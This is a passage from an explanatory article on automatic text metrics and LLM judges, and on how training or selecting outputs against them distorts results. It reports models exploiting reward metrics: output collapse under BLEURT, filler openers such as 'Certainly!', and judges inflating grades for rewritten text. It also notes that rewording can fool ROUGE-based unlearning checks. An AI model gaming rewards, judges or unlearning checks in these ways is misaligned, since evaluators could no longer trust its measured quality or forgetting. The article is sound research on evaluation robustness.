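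Combining BLEURT with BERTScore prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every output is different. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. The model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, equivalent to 96 equally common sentences. The model trained on both metrics had 11.55 bits. The hotel review contains almost none of the reference's words, so adding BERTScore, which matches word by word, was enough to rule it out.

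### When BLEU worked as a reward

*BLEUBERI* is the best evidence that training a system on BLEU can still make sense despite these results. The researchers trained three open language models to follow general instructions, such as requests for advice or a piece of writing. Each model wrote eight answers per instruction, and each answer's reward was its BLEU score against a reference answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models using a reward model, random rewards, or plain imitation of the references.

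The table shows average results on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
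| Imitation, as many steps as the BLEU run | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models and came close to the reward model, which takes far more resources to build and run. Random rewards brought no comparable gain, so the improvement came from the comparison with the references. Using BERTScore as the reward worked about equally well in a smaller test. But simple imitation (last row), given the same references and number of training steps, did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama, which weakens the case for BLEU.

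Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model, without knowing which version had written which answer. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other annotator did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. The comparison rules out a collapse like the one with BLEURT but can't detect a modest difference.

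The BLEU-trained model did slightly better than the one trained with the reward model on an automatic check of factual claims. It scored 54.2 against 50.5 on questions about history, and 89.0 against 87.0 on questions that called for long factual answers. The two models were level on the third set, which was about current facts.

Training on BLEU didn't generally lead to padding. The larger Qwen model's answers averaged 686 tokens after BLEU training, 554 after training with the reward model and 947 after one pass of imitation. On Llama, BLEU produced the shortest answers of the three, at 578 tokens. All methods produced similar amounts of repetition. The figures leave out the starting models, so they don't show whether training made answers longer. The smaller Qwen model did pick up one filler word, opening 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in under 1% of the references.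 The researchers think reinforcement learning amplified a tendency the model already had, since training with the reward model led to a similar habit of saying "Sure!".

### Why the result differed

Better references are part of the explanation. The main experiments used a mixture of human answers and answers from strong language models. In a smaller test on the larger Qwen model, the benchmark average was 45.3 with this mixture, 42.4 with references from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only 34.6 with references from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as with no training. Gemini was the strongest of these models on a public leaderboard, but its answers averaged about 670 tokens, and the model in training could write at most 512. BLEU's brevity penalty would then have rewarded the model in training for writing longer answers, almost regardless of content. This explanation is a guess,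 but it fits the study's finding that BLEU agreed less with people's preferences the more the references differed in length from the answers.

The starting models also matter. Qwen and Llama had learned to write fluent prose from enormous amounts of text before this training began, while the 2017 summariser had learned only from news articles and their summaries. A fluent model is less likely to produce fragments, so the reward has fewer to reinforce.

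The models were fluent but not yet good at following instructions. Before training, one answered a request for newspaper headlines with computer code and some Korean. When eight answers vary this much in quality, even a crude comparison of words like BLEU can pick out the ones that address the request. The choice of training data supports this, since the gains were largest on instructions where the model's first answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Training on the 1,000 hardest instructions gave an average score of 45.3, while training on the 1,000 easiest gave 33.4, slightly worse than no training.

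Comparing answers within a group also helps. The training method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's spread, so if an unusually worded reference lowers all eight scores equally, the penalty cancels out. In one example, the instruction asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The better answer scored only 0.18, but this was still higher than the worse answer's 0.10, and its extra matches with the reference included the figure 6.1 (billion) and the headings for the two languages. Within-group comparison can't be the main difference from the earlier work, though, because Paulus and colleagues also compared each summary with another summary of the same article.

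The amount of training may matter more. The main BLEU runs in *BLEUBERI* made a single pass through 5,000 instructions, and Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation helped but further optimisation did harm. *BLEUBERI* therefore supports using BLEU in moderation, but it does not show what a much longer run would do.

### Choosing and grading with the same metric

A metric can also distort results without any training, if developers use it both to choose a system's outputs and to grade them. Translation systems often use a metric to choose outputs, through a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Because there is no reference during translation, the system writes many candidates, uses the metric to compare each with all the others, and outputs the one with the highest average similarity. A good translation with unusual wording can be rejected for the same reason that a rewording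 scores badly against a reference.

*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) measured the distortion on English-to-German translation. An older, fairly small model generated 256 candidates for each sentence. The table shows how much each score changed, in points out of 100, compared with the model's output without this selection.

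| Metric used to choose | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | +0.9 | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +8.0 |

In every row, the metric used to choose the translations shows the largest gain. A developer who chose translations with COMET would report an eight-point improvement if they also graded with COMET, but a slight decline if they graded with BLEU. Soetedjo and colleagues call this overfitting, but some of the gain is probably real, since choosing by COMET also raised BLEURT and BERTScore. Without human ratings, the table can't show how much of it is.

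Agreement between neural metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, however, is weak evidence of better translation, because these metrics tend to share training data and design. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), using COMET to choose among 20 candidates from a stronger model raised the COMET score for English to Chinese from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. For about a third of the individual translations, COMET and a metric based on matching characters disagreed about whether the new version was better. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though by less. On translations that people had rated, COMET again overstated the quality of a system that used COMET to select its translations.

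The same thing happened with LLM judges. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose the translations, the average grade it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their scores on COMET and the character-based metric fell.

Selecting translations with a metric can still be worthwhile. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations chosen with neural metrics to the system's default output. But the size of the reported gain is unreliable when the same metric is used for both selection and evaluation. They propose using a set of other metrics to estimate the scores the compromised metric would have given, based on translations from systems that didn't select by it. On the 2024 WMT data, the corrected scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs.

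The influence is weaker when a metric is used only to select the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million using one of three metrics. On each metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric, but nearly all the metrics gave higher scores to models trained on selected data than to one trained on a random sample.

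In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the WMT organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and say that the later human ranking replaces it. Some developers are also changing how their systems choose among candidates. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidates by a round-robin vote, and reports that this correlates much better with human judgments than more standard methods do.

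Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, recommend running an older metric such as BLEU alongside COMET to catch empty or wrong-language translations, which share almost no words with the reference. They found that COMET gave empty translations an average score of 0.32 to 0.39, depending on the language pair. When the task was to translate into Russian, it gave Ukrainian translations 0.80, close to the 0.85 for correct Russian ones.

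### Whether learned rewards escape the problem

Most language models now learn from reward models or LLM judges instead of BLEU or ROUGE. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that this is less of a change than it seems. A reward model scores a text, as a metric does, and studies have found the same kinds of faults in both. Some reward models and judges favour longer or more confident answers, or good style over good content. Yet by Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of the citations in research on either reward models or metrics went to research on the other.

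Gehrmann describes a reward-model benchmark whose makers concluded that hard translation pairs needed more sophisticated methods, without having tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022. It picked the better translation into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On translations from Chinese into English, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%, so the example supports including metrics in such tests but doesn't show that they are better.

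Some rewards are easier to exploit than others, even when they have similar faults. Gehrmann notes that early metrics based on meaning led to less gaming than word overlap did, and researchers have since proposed other metrics as safer rewards. But BLEURT was also based on meaning, and optimising for it produced the hotel review. Gehrmann advises the two fields to share methods but keep the score used to train a system separate from the score used to evaluate it, because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

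### When a low score counts as success

Developers sometimes want similarity to be low. When they try to make a model forget a text, for instance because it is private or under copyright, they often check the result by prompting the model for the text and computing ROUGE against the original. They treat a low score as a sign that the model has forgotten it. But the faithful committee rewording (A) has a ROUGE-L F1 of only 0.190, although it gives both the decision and the reason. A model that answered with that sentence would appear to have forgotten the text, even though it could still report all of the content. Padding the answer with words that don't match the original would lower F1 further.

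In the 2025 research on hallucination detectors, ROUGE marked many correct answers as false. In a test of forgetting, the same mistake would count surviving knowledge as erased. If developers also train the model to lower its ROUGE score, it can easily do so by rewording its answers. A low score is reasonable evidence that a model no longer recites a text word for word, which may be enough for some copyright disputes. But it is poor evidence that the model has forgotten a patient's diagnosis, because it could still disclose the diagnosis in different words.

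## Metrics designed to ignore wording and filler

Instead of counting shared words, a language model can read the candidate and the reference and grade the candidate. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, an LLM judge can recognise that *turned the plan down* means *rejected the proposal*, but judges tend to give higher grades to texts that a language model has rewritten. A newer group of metrics uses the same language models only to estimate how much the candidate reveals about the reference.

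### How LLM judges respond to rewriting

In their 2026 tests, Xu and colleagues had four language models grade texts against references. On students' reviews of project proposals, the models' grades correlated with the instructor's at 0.528 to 0.631, while the best of the older metrics, BLEU, reached 0.256. The models' grades also correlated best with human ratings on the other three datasets that had them, although the correlations were only 0.208 to 0.315 for answers to medical questions.

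Each judge then underwent 30 manipulation tests, each combining a dataset with a change that should not raise the score. Scores rose significantly in 18 tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 for GPT-4o mini. The table adds up the results for all four judges.

| Manipulation | Tests | Tests in which the grade rose |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with the same meaning | 28 | 22 |
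| Hedging every claim | 20 | 20 |
| Exaggerating every claim | 20 | 19 |
| Shifting towards praise | 12 | 8 |
| Shifting towards criticism | 12 | 7 |
| Padding with fixed sentences | 28 | 7 |

Hedging and exaggeration both raised the grade almost every time, whereas a judge that favoured confident claims would have rewarded exaggeration and penalised hedging. The judges were most likely responding to the rewriting by a language model, which both changes involved. Padding, which leaves the original sentences unchanged, raised the grade in only a quarter of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its grades for padded reviews of project proposals by 0.77 standard deviations.

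Many of the increases were small. When a model rewrote ICLR reviews, the grades Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them rose by 0.25 standard deviations, and those from GPT-5 mini rose by 0.17. GPT-4o mini's grades were much easier to shift, and rose by 1.74 for the project reviews when a model made those reviews more favourable.

The judges were better at detecting lost content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four of the 37 degradation tests, in which the grade should fall. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed five each, and GPT-4o mini failed ten. On two of the three review datasets, GPT-4o mini didn't significantly lower its grade even when the review was of a different paper or proposal.

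Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test. In one degradation, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new text from very little material, such as the question alone for a medical answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these medical answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. But a model that knows some medicine may write a better answer than the original, which would make the higher grade correct. Grades also rose by 0.28 for news summaries written from only the headline and opening paragraph. This increase is harder to justify, although news stories put their main points first.

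### Grading against a checklist

A judge's overall impression matters less if the judge has to check a list of specific criteria, called a rubric. In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu tested two popular rubric-based benchmarks, HealthBench for medical questions and WildBench for general ones. They took answers that a model had already graded and damaged a growing share of the sentences by reversing their meaning, deleting them or adding irrelevant ones.

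Reversing sentences lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The lay summary of *RubricRobustness* treats this as a blind spot, because a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever an answer is damaged.

An answer that meets a checklist criterion still meets it after somebody adds an unrelated paragraph, so the score should fall only if a criterion covers relevance or concision, or if the filler confuses the judge. In a medical answer, however, filler can hide a warning that the patient needs to see.

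A judge's verdicts may also depend too little on the checklist. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by having a model rewrite a criterion to mean the opposite, leaving the answer unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some verdicts could correctly stay the same, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". Even so, the rates are low enough to suggest that the judge often based its verdict on its impression of the answer instead of on the criterion.

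Rubrics don't remove sensitivity to wording either. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of short student answers, replacing random words with synonyms made a model's grading less accurate.

### Why editing can't add information

The alternative to a judge is mutual information, a measure from information theory of how much knowing one text helps us predict another. If two referees have read the same paper carefully, one report helps us predict the other, because both reflect what is in the paper. A report full of remarks that would fit any paper doesn't help us predict the other report.

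Let X be the candidate, Y the reference, and X′ an altered version of the candidate. If whoever alters the candidate learns nothing new about the subject or the reference, then

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information. This is the data-processing inequality. It covers any rewording, padding or deletion, including random changes, because none of them can add information that the candidate didn't already contain. It is a statement about averages over many texts, so a single edit can still be lucky.

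Suppose half of all papers are sound and half are flawed, and two referees each reach the right verdict 90% of the time. They both recommend acceptance for 41% of papers, both recommend rejection for 41%, and split each way for 9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 25%. One measure of mutual information, based on what statisticians call total variation, is half the sum of the four gaps:

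½ × (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.32.

The figure drops to 0.16 if the first referee replaces a random half of the verdicts with "the paper may have some merit", and to 0 if the referee always recommends acceptance.

A referee who reverses every verdict still gets 0.32, because anyone who knew this could reverse them back. The inequality therefore guarantees only that a reversal won't raise the information. Whether a metric based on mutual information penalises the reversed committee decision (B) depends on how the metric estimates the information.

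In 2005, Miller and colleagues proposed paying reviewers according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's. This requires knowing how likely each report is given the other, which is feasible when reports can only be "good" or "bad", but not when they are free text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to estimate those probabilities. On ICLR reviews, the resulting scores were highest on average for human reviews, lower for GPT-4 reviews and lowest for GPT-3.5 reviews.

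### GEM

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* turned this method into a metric called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information). A language model first rewrites and summarises both the candidate and the reference in a standard style, so that a shared way of writing doesn't count as shared information. A second model then estimates the probability of the reference twice, once with the candidate in its prompt and once without. The score is

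log p(reference given candidate) − log p(reference).

The model computes each probability one token at a time, as it does when generating text, and multiplies the results. The score is positive if the candidate makes the reference easier to predict.

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose that without a candidate the model assigns 0.3 to the committee rejecting the proposal and, given a rejection, 0.1 to cost being the reason. The whole reference then gets 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

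| Candidate | Rejection | Cost as the reason | Whole reference | GEM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewording | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 2.89 |
| C, fragment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| D, padded fragment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| B, reversed decision | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | −0.69 |

The scores use natural logarithms, so A's score is ln(0.54/0.03). The scores put the texts in the order a reader would choose. B's score is negative because the language model interprets *accepted* literally, although a reader who knew that the writer always reported the opposite decision could learn just as much from B.

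A candidate can also help to predict a reference for trivial reasons. If a review says that the paper proposes a new learning algorithm, words such as "training" become more likely in every other review of that paper. A variant called GEM-S puts the paper's abstract in both prompts, so the candidate gets credit only for information beyond the abstract.

In the 2025 tests on ICLR reviews, GEM scores fell by 0.401 standard deviations when every other sentence was deleted, and by 0.058 and 0.107 after rewrites by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Rewording had 14% and 27% as much effect as deletion, while for BLEU it had more than three times as much effect as deletion. A GPT-4o judge did about as well as GEM on this ratio. But rewriting and padding raised the judge's scores slightly, and its scores for reviews written from the abstract alone were 0.715 higher than for real ones. For the abstract-only reviews,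 GEM scores were 0.191 lower and GEM-S scores 0.566 lower.

GEM's stability under rewriting comes partly from information theory and partly from its first step, which rewrites every text and so undoes much of a manipulator's rewriting before scoring begins. On the project reviews, the version without this step had a correlation of 0.300 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.431 for GEM and 0.479 for GEM-S.

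### TVD-MI

GEM needs access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, proposed a metric that needs only a yes or no. TVD-MI, named after total variation distance, uses a language model to decide whether two texts come from the same source. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the question is whether the candidate and the reference describe the same item. The model answers it for the candidate's own reference and again for a reference about something else, and the score is

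answer for the matching reference − answer for the unrelated reference.

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a candidate scores 1 when the model's answer is yes for its own reference and no for an unrelated one, and 0 when both answers are the same. The average over a dataset is the share of yes answers for matching pairs minus the share for unrelated pairs. If those shares are 90% and 10%, the average is 0.8.

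Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o mini wrote about 30 versions of each text, some faithful and others low-effort or deliberately misleading, and then compared them. TVD-MI gave the faithful versions clearly higher scores on all ten datasets. On summaries of Reddit posts, it also kept working after superficial changes such as switching the case of every fifth letter. Its AUROC for telling a pair of faithful summaries from a pair with one bad summary stayed between 0.71 and 0.76. GPT-4o mini used as an ordinary judge, with access to the original post, got between 0.54 and 0.67.

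The superficial changes slightly raised TVD-MI's scores. Padding summaries with a row of X's raised the average by 0.029, which is within the margin of error, and inserting short codes generated from the context raised it by 0.113. Robertson and Koyejo point out that the data-processing inequality applies when a writer reworks one text independently of the other, but not when the writer adds useless material that the other text also contains. For example, if two reviewers agree in advance to mention the same obscure detail, their reviews will share more information without being any better.

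A larger weakness is that TVD-MI can score a wrong or nearly empty text almost as high as a good one if the text is still recognisably about its subject. Faithful reviews of ICLR papers averaged 0.901, reviews with manipulated results 0.893 and low-effort reviews 0.894. On news articles, summaries that presented a conspiracy theory scored 0.623 and human-written summaries 0.636. The ordinary judge did worse, giving the conspiracy theories 0.703 and the human summaries 0.234.

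### Checking one statement at a time

Xu and colleagues addressed this by splitting each reference into separate statements. A language model then decides, for each statement, whether the candidate supports it. This resembles scoring by inference, but it checks single claims instead of whole sentences. The score simplifies to

share of the matching reference's statements that the candidate supports − share of the unrelated reference's statements that it supports.

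Suppose the candidate is a review of a machine-learning paper, and the unrelated reference reviews a different paper.

| Matching reference | Unrelated reference |
|---|---|
| The paper is clearly written | The paper is clearly written |
| The experiments use only one dataset | The method is too slow |
| The main proof has a gap | There is no comparison with earlier work |
| The code is missing | The title is misleading |

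A candidate that mentions only the single dataset supports one of the four matching statements and none of the unrelated ones, so it scores 1/4 − 0 = 0.25. If the reviewer adds "the paper is well written", the candidate supports two matching statements and one unrelated one, and the score stays at 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Without the subtraction, this remark would have doubled the score. Pointing out the gap in the proof raises the score to 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

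Filler won't always cancel in a single comparison, because the unrelated reviewer may not have commented on the writing. Xu and colleagues therefore average over four unrelated references. The source of those references also affects what counts as filler. If they cover every kind of machine-learning paper, a vague remark that would fit any image-recognition paper can still raise the score, because it fits the matching reference better than most of the unrelated ones. Drawing the unrelated references from image-recognition papers would remove that advantage.

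For the committee sentences, the model could split the reference into two statements, that the committee rejected the proposal and that the costs were too high. If the unrelated references contribute nothing, the rewording (A) scores 1 and the three versions of the fragment (C, D and E) score 0.5. The reversed decision (B) also scores 0.5, because it gets the costs right and the metric treats a contradicted statement like a missing one. B's score depends on how the model splits the reference, and would be 0 if the second statement were instead that the committee rejected the proposal because of its cost.

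The metric measures only how much of the reference the candidate covers. Adding false claims therefore doesn't lower the score unless they stop the model from finding support for true ones.

### How the metrics compared

The table shows the 2026 test results. The correlations with human ratings are for student reviews from several classes, reviews of project proposals, news summaries and medical answers.

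| Metric | Student reviews | Project proposals | News summaries | Medical answers | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.400 | 0.315 | 5 | 20 |
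| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 4 | 18 |

The most informative comparison is between the statement-level metric and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, because both used the same model. The model could be manipulated in 20 of the 30 tests when it graded quality, and in none when it checked statements and the program subtracted the results for unrelated references. The improvement must therefore come from the method, not from a better model.

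TVD-MI's perfect record on manipulation is less impressive because it barely responded to anything. It didn't penalise compression to a tenth of the original length on five of the seven datasets, and it didn't penalise reversed opinions on two of the three sets of reviews. A reversed review is still plainly about the same paper. The statement-level metric handled reversals better. On the student reviews from several classes, reversing the opinion lowered its score by 0.84 standard deviations but raised BLEU by 0.63.

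The statement-level metric failed three tests, all involving texts written from weak material, such as a headline or a question. Its scores for these texts didn't change significantly, whereas the strongest judges mostly raised theirs. The metric can also pass a test without being very sensitive. Removing every other sentence from the student reviews lowered its score by 0.25 standard deviations, while the four judges' grades fell by 0.39 to 0.59.

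Five of GEM's seven failures came from ICLR reviews. One was the rewriting test, which GEM had passed in 2025. This time its score rose by 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.05. The reorganised layout of the new rewrites may not be the only cause, because the model used to standardise the style also changed, from GPT-4o to Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges' scores rose much more on the same reviews.

If a metric is judged by how much its score changes in either direction, GEM did better than its failure suggests. On the same rewritten reviews, the statement-level metric's score changed twice as much as GEM's, but that metric passed because its score fell, by 0.14.

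A significance test can also miss a larger increase than one it detects. Padding raised TVD-MI by 0.12 on news summaries, more than rewriting raised GEM, but the margin of error was 0.13, so TVD-MI passed. TVD-MI scores are noisy because each depends on a few yes-or-no answers. The statement-level metric is usually less noisy, although its results also vary with how the model splits the references and which unrelated references the program draws.

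That extra stability takes more computation. If each reference contains ten statements, checking a candidate against one matching reference and four unrelated ones takes 50 decisions, while a judge assigns a single grade.

### How far the guarantee goes

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, which nobody can calculate for real texts. If a metric's average score is always within ε of the true value, manipulation can raise that score by as much as 2ε, because the original texts may score up to ε too low and the altered texts up to ε too high. With an ε of 0.05, an average score of 0.40 could rise to 0.50 without any new information.

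The estimate has to be this accurate for every manipulation, including texts unlike anything in the language model's training data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong condition and that ε may be large for such texts. They have no measured value for ε, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result for the statement-level metric. Its expected score can't exceed the true mutual information, no matter how many mistakes the language model makes. By the data-processing inequality, manipulating the text can't add information, so it can raise the expected score only up to the amount of information in the original. If a set of reviews has mutual information of 0.6 and scores 0.4, rewriting can't raise its expected score above 0.6.

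Under this rule, a system that gives the same output for every task has an expected score of zero. Even if a language model rated the caption "A man is playing" and the German hotel review as matches for everything, they would get no credit, because they would also match the unrelated references. GEM lacks this protection, so an uninformative text could still raise its score by providing an example of what reviews usually look like, which makes any review easier to predict.

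The statement-level metric isn't yet a safe target for training. A system in training is usually given the article or question it is writing about, so it can add true but useless details, which the inequality doesn't rule out. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a writer could increase the overlap by including as many specifics about the source as possible, but they haven't tested this. Xu and colleagues leave training on their metrics to future work.

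The metric's inventors also designed the tests it passed, so an independent test with new manipulations would be more convincing. They started with 12 combinations of information measure, estimation method and text unit, and ran the manipulation tests only on three that had correlated well with human ratings. Five of the 12 correlated negatively with human ratings on at least one dataset, so basing a metric on mutual information doesn't by itself make it useful.

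### Agreement with people and with other references

On all four rated datasets, the best judge agreed with people more closely than any of the metrics based on mutual information did. The gap was widest for news summaries, at 0.477 against 0.208. Even BERTScore, at 0.252, did slightly better than these metrics there. Some of the gap is expected, because the ratings of the summaries include fluency, which these metrics are meant to ignore, and because people can reward padding, as the NeurIPS experiment showed. But a developer who wants to know which of two summaries readers will prefer has good reason to use a judge, as long as nobody has optimised the summaries for it.

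These metrics also depend on references that contain independent information. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* warns that if every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. Its reviews would predict the references best because GPT-4o wrote both, even if the reviews were wrong about the paper. The problem will grow as language models write more of the references.

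Scoring against human references can reward the wrong kind of information too. When the same study used GEM to compare models as reviewers, several large models scored higher than the human reviewers. The researchers suspected that the models were repeating strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, which busy human reviewers often leave out. When the researchers added those points to both prompts, so that repeating them earned no credit, the human reviewers scored highest.

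Even with good references, TVD-MI measures shared information rather than correctness. If one referee finds a fatal error that the others miss, the discovery doesn't help predict their reviews, so it doesn't raise the score. If all the referees make the same mistake, repeating it raises the score. Robertson and Koyejo therefore advise against using TVD-MI alone to rank texts.
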